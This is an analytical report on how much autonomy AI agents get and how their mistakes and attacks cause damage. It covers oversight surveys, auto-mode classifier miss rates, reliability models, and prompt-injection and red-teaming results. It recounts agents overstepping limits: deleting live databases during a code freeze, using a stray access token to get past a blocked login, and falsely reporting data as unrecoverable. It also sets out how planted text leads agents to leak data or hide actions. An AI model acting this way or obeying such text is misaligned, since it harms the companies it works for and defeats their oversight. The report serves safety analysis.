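Even if the share of companies making at least moderate use of agents reaches 62% by autumn 2027, we could infer little about risk from that figure without knowing what the agents may do before anyone reviews it. For example, a shop whose agent pays refunds without review loses money on every overpayment, including those an employee would have caught if asked to approve the refunds first.

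The usual phrase for supervision, "a human in the loop", is as broad as "oversight" in Deloitte's August survey, so it doesn't show how much agents do without human approval.

### What engineers reported in 2025

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed other engineers between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot. They found that 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, including 47% that ran for fewer than five.

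In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had fixed the order of the tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't choose different tasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect real systems.

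The paper's abstract also reports that 74% of the deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". That wording is a little too strong, because 74% is the share that used human evaluation at all. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by another language model. The 74% figure also covers checks during development, not just on live work. The interviews are clearer about human approval. In one case, the agent recommends a fix to a computer system and an engineer has to approve it before anything changes.

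Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. Even with random samples, the margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points. The samples weren't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events linked to the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how leading teams work, and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

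Limiting the number of steps an agent takes also does little to limit the damage it can do. The refund agent described earlier sends the money on its third tool call, so it would count among the 68% even if nobody approved its payments.

### What Anthropic measured

Records of actual use avoid some of these problems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses two sets of the company's records. One comes from Claude Code, its coding agent, where researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude.

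In Claude Code, the agent usually works alone only briefly. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Later that month this figure fell somewhat, while the number of users was growing fast.

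The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, companies could give agents much more freedom without waiting for better models.

Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
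| Sessions with automatic approval of every action | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures are averages for each level of experience, so they don't show that the people who turned off approval are the ones who interrupt. Also, 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with safety. And an interruption helps only if it comes in time, which is much easier with a long programming task than with a single command that deletes a database.

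Agents built by other companies showed a similar pattern. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share falls because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Across all these tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high. Claude classified the calls, and researchers who checked its work by hand found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But customers may also review some actions later, in systems that Anthropic can't observe.

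ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* gives a similar figure from the software company Dynatrace, whose survey of 919 senior leaders found that people verified seven in ten agent decisions. The figures may be similar only by coincidence, because verifying a decision is a stricter standard than being involved "in some way".

The 0.8% share of irreversible actions also depends on the kind of work the agents were doing. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where an agent may make dozens of small edits that anyone can reverse. The refund agent makes about five calls to settle a complaint, and two of them (40%), the payment and the email to the customer, are irreversible. Companies that use agents for payments or customer service should therefore count their own irreversible actions rather than rely on Anthropic's average. Even at 0.8%,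 the sample contained about 8,000 irreversible actions, though some may have been tests.

### Four ways to review an agent's actions

A company can have a person approve every action an agent takes, restrict what the agent can reach, have a second model screen its actions, or let it act without any checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares these options for a coding agent. The table shows what would happen under each option if the agent tried to delete a folder its user still needed.

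| Method | What happens to the folder | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | The agent waits for the user to click "approve" | Constant interruptions, which people learn to click through |
| Restricted environment | The agent can delete only an isolated copy | Someone must set up access for each new tool |
| A second model screens actions | The model blocks the deletion if it judges that the user didn't ask for it | The model is sometimes wrong |
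| No review | The agent deletes it | Nothing stops a mistake |

Companies should probably combine these methods. Restrictions such as the refund cap described earlier work well for narrow jobs, but some agents need broad access to be useful. An agent that repairs a live website can't work only on an isolated copy, so a person or another model has to judge at least some of its actions.

### Approval fatigue

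Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who have to approve a long series of actions stop paying close attention to them. This can make approving every action less safe than it seems, even though it sounds like the safest choice after full isolation.

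A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because an attentive user would accept 97% of the requested actions if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review its work, though a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary approval request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, as expected if testers were getting tired.

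Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session about five out of six testers approved the command. Some may never have read the requests, and others may not have understood them. The testers also had less reason to be careful than they would at work, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing of their own was at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

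Many users had already stopped reviewing actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of the command-line version's active users had given some commands standing permission. Without automatic screening, these users' agents would often have acted with no review.

### Letting a second model decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow. Enterprise customers at first had to switch auto mode on themselves.

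In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without checks. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to allow them. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one re-examines whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

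An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

The classifier's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it allows, depends on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions (early version) | 52 | 17% |
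| Artificial attempts to leak data (early version) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the research firm Apollo Research (improved version) | – | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday mistakes because it comes from real work, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Rewriting the classifier's instructions either failed to fix this or caused worse problems elsewhere.

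The 7% is down from 12% before Anthropic improved the classifier. It includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic to help with those improvements, so it may make the classifier look slightly better than it is. But the classifier also improved on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, catching about half of those it had previously missed.

In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People blocked 143, including only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have cut missed commands from 116 to 110. For routine requests like these, having a person click "approve" as well adds almost no protection. A specialist who takes ten minutes over a rare and important change should do much better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

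Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because flagged sessions don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

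In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that automatic screening is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He objected that the screen would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

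That objection is a good one, because an agent may get several attempts. If each dangerous attempt has an 11% chance of getting past the classifier and the session stops after three blocks in a row, there is about a 30% chance (1 − 0.89³) that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The true figure is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks an action once will often block a similar one. But an agent that doesn't have the payment system's password can't make a payment through it, however many times it tries.

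Restricting access has drawbacks too, as every new tool needs its own set-up and people who find that tedious may switch the restrictions off. A company can combine the two approaches by first removing any access the job doesn't require and then letting a model screen the remaining actions. It can reserve human approval for the few that are irreversible, since someone who gets two requests a day is more likely to read them than someone who gets a hundred.

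### Are companies becoming more cautious?

Surveys from the past year and a half suggest that most companies still limit what agents may do alone. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work (Fortune, 2025). A year later, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reported that agent use had risen sharply among 1,100 developers and other technology professionals surveyed by the programming website Stack Overflow, but that most of their organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

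Enterprises appear to have suddenly become more cautious about letting AI agents act without human approval. The technology publication VentureBeat asked in its August survey whether agents could change live systems without human review after passing automated tests (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

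About 118 of the 140 respondents in August worked at organisations with autonomous agents. If the July sample was about as large, the 19-point fall is roughly three standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each month. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases. That doesn't explain the fall, since the share also dropped among people with the final say, from 88% to 61%, but the July and August respondents may have differed in other ways.

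The fall looks smaller against an earlier survey in the series, in which two-thirds allowed or were preparing for unreviewed changes, according to Machine Learning Times. July's figure may therefore have been unusually high. Companies are unlikely to have become bolder and then much more cautious within a few months, and the series fluctuates, as KPMG's does.

The share of organisations that allow unreviewed changes is more useful than its trend. In August, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Organisations have reason to be careful, because 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release reported that in the past year at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

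A survey from the same month by Caylent, which sells cloud services including help with running agents, gives a very different impression. *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that 59.5% of 200 leaders at large North American organisations were already running agents autonomously in live systems. The 98% in the title includes every leader who could name a condition under which they would let agents make changes alone, even if that condition was too strict for any current agent to meet.

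Google uses AI to write most of its new code while people keep control of the result. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026, and human developers reviewed the AI-written code. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that parts of AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved.

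According to company figures reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person's input, and people checked every change before release. The share that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If its log-odds kept rising at the same rate, 1.2 a year, the share would reach about 31% by September 2027. Two measurements five months apart are too few for a reliable forecast, but even at this fast pace, a leading AI company would still involve people in most of its code changes at the end of Deloitte's two-year period.

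Code is also easier to supervise than most office work, because engineers can test a change before it goes live. Elsewhere, people may not keep up with what agents produce. Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work* reports a July and August 2026 survey of 400 data and technology executives about agents that analyse business data. Only 24% could evaluate all the findings their agents generated. Evaluation by other agents was the main method for 29%, and 53% expected it to be their main method within two years.

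This is another survey forecast, published by a company that sells data software, and it concerns findings rather than actions such as payments. But it does suggest that many companies will handle the growing volume by having AI do the checking too. If the checking model tends to miss the same mistakes that the working model makes, it will catch fewer of them than its average score suggests.

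## How an agent's mistakes become damage

A mistake that gets past review can do harm even if there is no attacker and the agent is only trying to do what its user asked. The damage depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and what it has permission to do.

### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that any mistake ruins the task, and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*. Each further step multiplies this by *p*, so the chance of completing the task is *pⁿ*.

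| Success per step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

The refund agent makes about five tool calls per complaint. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent would mishandle about 49 complaints in every 1,000. On a 100-step task, it would fail more often than it succeeded. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows ten times as many steps for the same chance of success, so a small improvement per step can suddenly make a long task practical.

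The model overstates the failure rate because agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share *r* of them, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine mistakes in ten does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. But this only applies to mistakes the agent can repair. If it pays $600 instead of $60, it can't take the money back, even if it notices the mistake.

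An early error can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors raised the error rate at later steps for models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3, when allowed to reason, stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. According to the paper, asking a model to reconsider can also spoil a correct answer, so telling an agent to double-check everything can add errors as well as remove them.

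### Testing the model on real tasks

METR's time-horizon tests show how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of the task fits the results on 170 tasks reasonably well. This is the *pⁿ* model with minutes in place of steps. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), so *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

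The rule implies that a model is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. METR roughly estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, so the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better than the rule predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so the rule predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

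Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew his claim of a constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

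A falling failure rate means that agents do worse on short tasks than the constant rate suggests. With *k* at 0.6, the ten minutes in the example above shrink to under 40 seconds. But Ord points out that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so nobody can currently say how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below 99%.

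The failure rate may not actually fall within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, and half of the tasks are of each kind. It completes 63% of 10-step tasks. If it had one constant failure rate for all tasks, it would then complete 39% of 20-step tasks, but it completes 47%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant within each task.

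Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. When Zhao used them, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate. That could mean that errors build on each other, or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents. The result also depends on assumptions that these data can't test. In METR's newer data, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao counted only tasks whose length was measured by timing people.

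### Success by kind of task

In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of OpenAI researchers' real work tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. The 46% would fall to 21% and March's 23% to 5%, but OpenAI found 35% and 13%. Agents therefore did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps partly because researchers only hand over a long task when they think an agent can manage it.

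The kind of task mattered more than its length. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, adds two categories to those in OpenAI's summary.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
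| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

The agent mostly reads and reports in the top two rows, and builds or changes something in the other three. Five categories at one company can't establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that an agent that does well on reports may not do as well when it is given more power, so a company should test it on the job it will actually do.

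These are rates of unfinished or faulty work, which is usually harmless if someone notices it, but people may not. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

### Consistency

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time might always succeed on the same three tasks out of five and always fail on the other two. Testing will then reveal which tasks it fails, and the company can avoid giving it those. But if the agent succeeds on three attempts out of five at every task, a successful test is little evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

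To measure the difference, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. Of these, 165 were general research questions from a benchmark called GAIA. The other 26 came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. (τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them.)

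Their consistency score for a task is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. A task run five times scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0.04 if three runs succeed. The agent with predictable weak spots would therefore score 1 overall and the erratic one 0.04, though both succeed 60% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study's public dashboard, in Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *Provider* pages, gives these results for the airline tasks:

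| Model | Average success | Consistency | Tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 21% | 0.76 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 82% | 0.79 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 81% | 0.86 | 97% |

Average success quadrupled while consistency barely changed. An agent would score 0.79 if one of its five runs gave a different result on a third of the tasks and all five runs agreed on the rest. At an airline, such an agent would give some customers a refund and refuse others with the same claim.

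However, the comparison is a bit unfair to the newer models, because the score counts reliable failure as consistency. A model that failed every task every time would score a perfect 1, and much of Claude 3 Haiku's 0.76 must come from tasks it could never do. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times in five has become far more useful, but its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. The consistency scores are therefore weaker evidence that reliability has lagged than the headline suggests.

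Repeated runs of METR's tasks have the same outcome more often than independent runs would. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites another analysis, in which requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, because four runs contain as many chances to fail as one task four times as long.

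An erratic agent would do less damage if it could tell when it was about to fail and ask for help. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after every task. Newer models have become good at estimating their overall success rate but are still poor at telling which tasks they failed. When an airline task that Gemini 3.5 Flash got right was compared with one it got wrong, the model was more confident about the right one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. So a company can't rely on an agent's confidence ratings to decide which cases a person should see.

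### Severity

A badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally against an agent's success rate. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of its tasks, and each failure costs $5 of an employee's time. A second agent fails on only 1%, but one in a hundred of those failures costs $100,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the first agent's failures would cost $5,000 and the second's about $100,000.

Rabanser and colleagues reported safety separately from their overall reliability score so that rare disasters would not be lost in a good average. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule 64% of the time, while the two newer models did so between 3% and 6% of the time. Few of the remaining violations were severe, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

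The test had only 26 tasks, so the rates for the newer models are based on a handful of violations. Another language model, GPT-4o, did the judging. A sample this small also can't measure the rate of a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks, and the best evidence so far on disasters that rare comes from accidents.

### Replit, July 2025

Two accidents are unusually well documented because the people affected described them publicly within days. They show how such damage happens, though not how often.

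In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit, in a 12-day experiment reported by NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but the agent deleted the application's live database.

The agent was doing development work but also had permission to change the live data. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account without access to what went wrong.

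The agent's second mistake was to tell Lemkin that the database could not be restored and that every version was gone, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. He tried to restore it anyway and succeeded. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. Lemkin had relied on an instruction, which a model may fail to follow. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which would have prevented the accident by denying the agent access to the live database. The company also improved its restore function and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

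A chat assistant making the first mistake would have suggested a command that deletes the database, and Lemkin would almost certainly not have run it himself during his own code freeze. Any chat assistant could have made the second mistake, which consisted only of false text. If Lemkin had believed that text, the loss could have become permanent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the attached backups with a single command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

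The agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security* reports that the agent's login details didn't match, and it looked for a way around the problem without being asked. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it worked for every operation at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, including deletion.

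The agent then deleted a storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent later said it had guessed how volumes worked across the test and live systems instead of checking. Railway's software carried out the command without asking for confirmation. It also kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased both.

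Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The data loss may not have been permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped to restore data, though full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. He had an interest in saying so because his company had chosen the agent, but the facts support him. A token limited to web addresses could not have deleted anything, and backups stored elsewhere would have survived. A confirmation step would also have helped, but only if it required a person, because an agent can confirm its own command.

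With a chat assistant, the same wrong guess would have been a line of advice such as "delete this volume and create a new one". An employee might have followed it, and the token would have been just as dangerous in their hands. But they would first have had to find it in an unrelated file and decide to use it for something it wasn't meant for. The agent took those steps within a routine job, before anyone knew there was a decision to make. (Whether an agent that looks for a way around a barrier is making a mistake or disobeying is a separate question.)

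In both accidents, a single wrong action was enough to cause the damage because the agent had permission to destroy live data. The *pⁿ* model, in which small risks add up over many steps, therefore explains little about either one. Shorter tasks give an agent fewer chances to take such an action, but only narrower permissions or a way to undo the action limit the damage.

### What the safeguards miss

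Four safeguards would have prevented or reduced the damage at Replit or PocketOS, and each has gaps.

| Safeguard | Effect in these accidents | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | PocketOS could have restored its data at once | Work done since the last backup; payments and emails already sent |
| Separate test system | Replit's agent could not have touched the live database | Agents whose job is on the live system; passwords that work on both |
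| Least privilege | The token for web addresses could not have deleted a volume | Mistakes within the agent's own job |
| Undo, or a delay before deletion | Both companies could have reversed the command | Anything that has left the company; mistakes nobody notices in time |

These safeguards may not protect a company that has them. PocketOS had a test system and backups, but the token connected the test system to the live one, and the backups were stored where the same command could delete them. A company can check for this by asking what the agent could destroy if it used every password it can find, including those it was never meant to have. It should also practise restoring its data, because Lemkin's case shows that people may not know during an accident whether a restore will work.

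Least privilege is probably the most valuable of the four because it is in place before a mistake happens and doesn't depend on anyone noticing. But it can't stop an agent from doing its permitted job badly. A refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, and wrong amounts were the most common violation in the airline tests. Only a limit on the amount, or a person's approval for large sums, reduces the loss from such errors.

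Delaying an action that can't be undone can leave a short time to cancel it. A shop could hold the agent's emails for ten minutes and its refunds until the evening, and keep deleted files for 30 days. Customers would wait a little longer for their money, and the delay only helps if a person or program checks for mistakes before it ends.

None of this helps much with mistakes that go unnoticed. A deleted database stops the business, so people notice within minutes. An agent that enters the wrong discount in 2,000 customer records causes no outage, and the shop may not find out for three months. By then every backup from the past 30 days contains the error, and restoring an older one would erase three months of correct work. The shop needs a record of each change the agent made, with the old and new values, so that it can reverse only those 2,000 entries.

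## How attackers and malicious users turn agents to harm

A low error rate in ordinary work is weak evidence that an agent is safe under attack. In ordinary work, an agent destroys a database only if it happens to make that mistake, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging action and keep trying until an agent carries it out. Attackers have two main ways to do harm: they can take over a company's agent by planting instructions in something it reads, or they can use their own agent.

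### Why planted text works

Most software keeps commands and data apart. When a website looks up the name a customer typed into a form, it can send the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Many early websites joined the two into one line of text, which let attackers type commands into the name box. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of database commands, and sending the two separately largely prevents it.

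Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. A language model has no separate input for data, so the developer's rules, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened all reach it as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to give less weight to text from strangers. But the model respects those marks only because of its training, and it sometimes fails to.

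Drawing a stricter boundary would be hard anyway, because instructions in the data are often legitimate. If a customer writes, "Please send the replacement to my new address," the shop wants its agent to do so. The agent has to judge which requests the sender is entitled to make, and an attacker can mislead it.

Planted text can also mislead a chat assistant, for example into recommending a dishonest seller, but the user still has to act on the recommendation. An agent can read the text in one turn of its loop and act on it in the next, and its user may never find out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that users tend to see only an agent's final message, and that the full log of its tool calls is usually too long to check.

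### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

Suppose a shop's agent can read customers' emails, open any order record and send replies. A fraudster emails a complaint about a broken lamp and adds a request for other customers' addresses, worded so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction from the shop. The agent looks up the addresses and includes them in its reply. The agent routinely looks up orders and answers emails, so neither tool call looks unusual.

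The shop can prevent this by removing any one of the three conditions, but each option has a cost.

| Condition removed | Change | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent can open only orders placed from the sender's email address | It can't help customers who write from another address |
| Untrusted content | Customers choose a problem from a menu instead of writing | They can't explain anything unusual |
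| A way out | An employee reads and sends every reply | Staff time, and approval fatigue |

Researchers have demonstrated such leaks repeatedly. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from a few weeks in 2025. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the system. The models could presumably still follow planted instructions, but they could no longer send out the data they found.

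Customers can undo that protection by combining tools. Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets users mix tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files and another may fetch web pages, and no supplier is responsible for the combination. It is also difficult to block every route by which data can leave. Willison notes that even loading an image or showing the user a link can send data to an attacker.

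Most of the cases on Willison's list are researchers' findings rather than known thefts. AgentWiki describes one with real consequences, involving the coding tool Cline. An attacker took over an AI program that sorted bug reports by planting text in the title of a report. The attack led to the theft of publishing credentials and the release of a malicious software package.

The three conditions describe data theft, but an agent can do other kinds of harm when only some of them are met. A fraudster who wants an undeserved refund needs only an agent that reads emails and can make payments. In an example from Dziemian and colleagues, planted text makes an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user misses the deadline even though no data leaves the mailbox.

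Researchers at Meta built on Willison's conditions in their Agents Rule of Two. It widens the third condition to include any change the agent can make, and lets an agent meet all three conditions only if a person supervises it. The shop's refund agent meets all three because it reads strangers' emails, opens customer records and pays out money, so under the rule it needs supervision.

### What the red-teaming competitions found

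Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public red-teaming competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. They attacked either directly, by talking to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by planting text in something the agent would read.

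| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopting harmful objectives | 7.0% | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text was almost nine times as effective as a direct request at getting agents to take prohibited actions. Developers had trained models for years to refuse harmful requests from users, which may explain part of the gap. Every model broke its rules in every scenario at least once.

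These are success rates per session. The competition produced about 62,000 violations from 1.8 million attempts, so only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. But a real attacker can also make many attempts, and each one costs very little.

The follow-up competition, which Dziemian and colleagues report, used only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its final message. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

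The results of the two competitions aren't directly comparable. The first competition's 27.1% is a share of sessions, while the second's range of 0.5% to 8.5% is a share of attempts, and the second set a harder task by requiring concealment. The overall rates per attempt were nearly the same, at 3.4% and 3.2%, but that doesn't show a lack of progress, because the 3.4% includes direct attacks.

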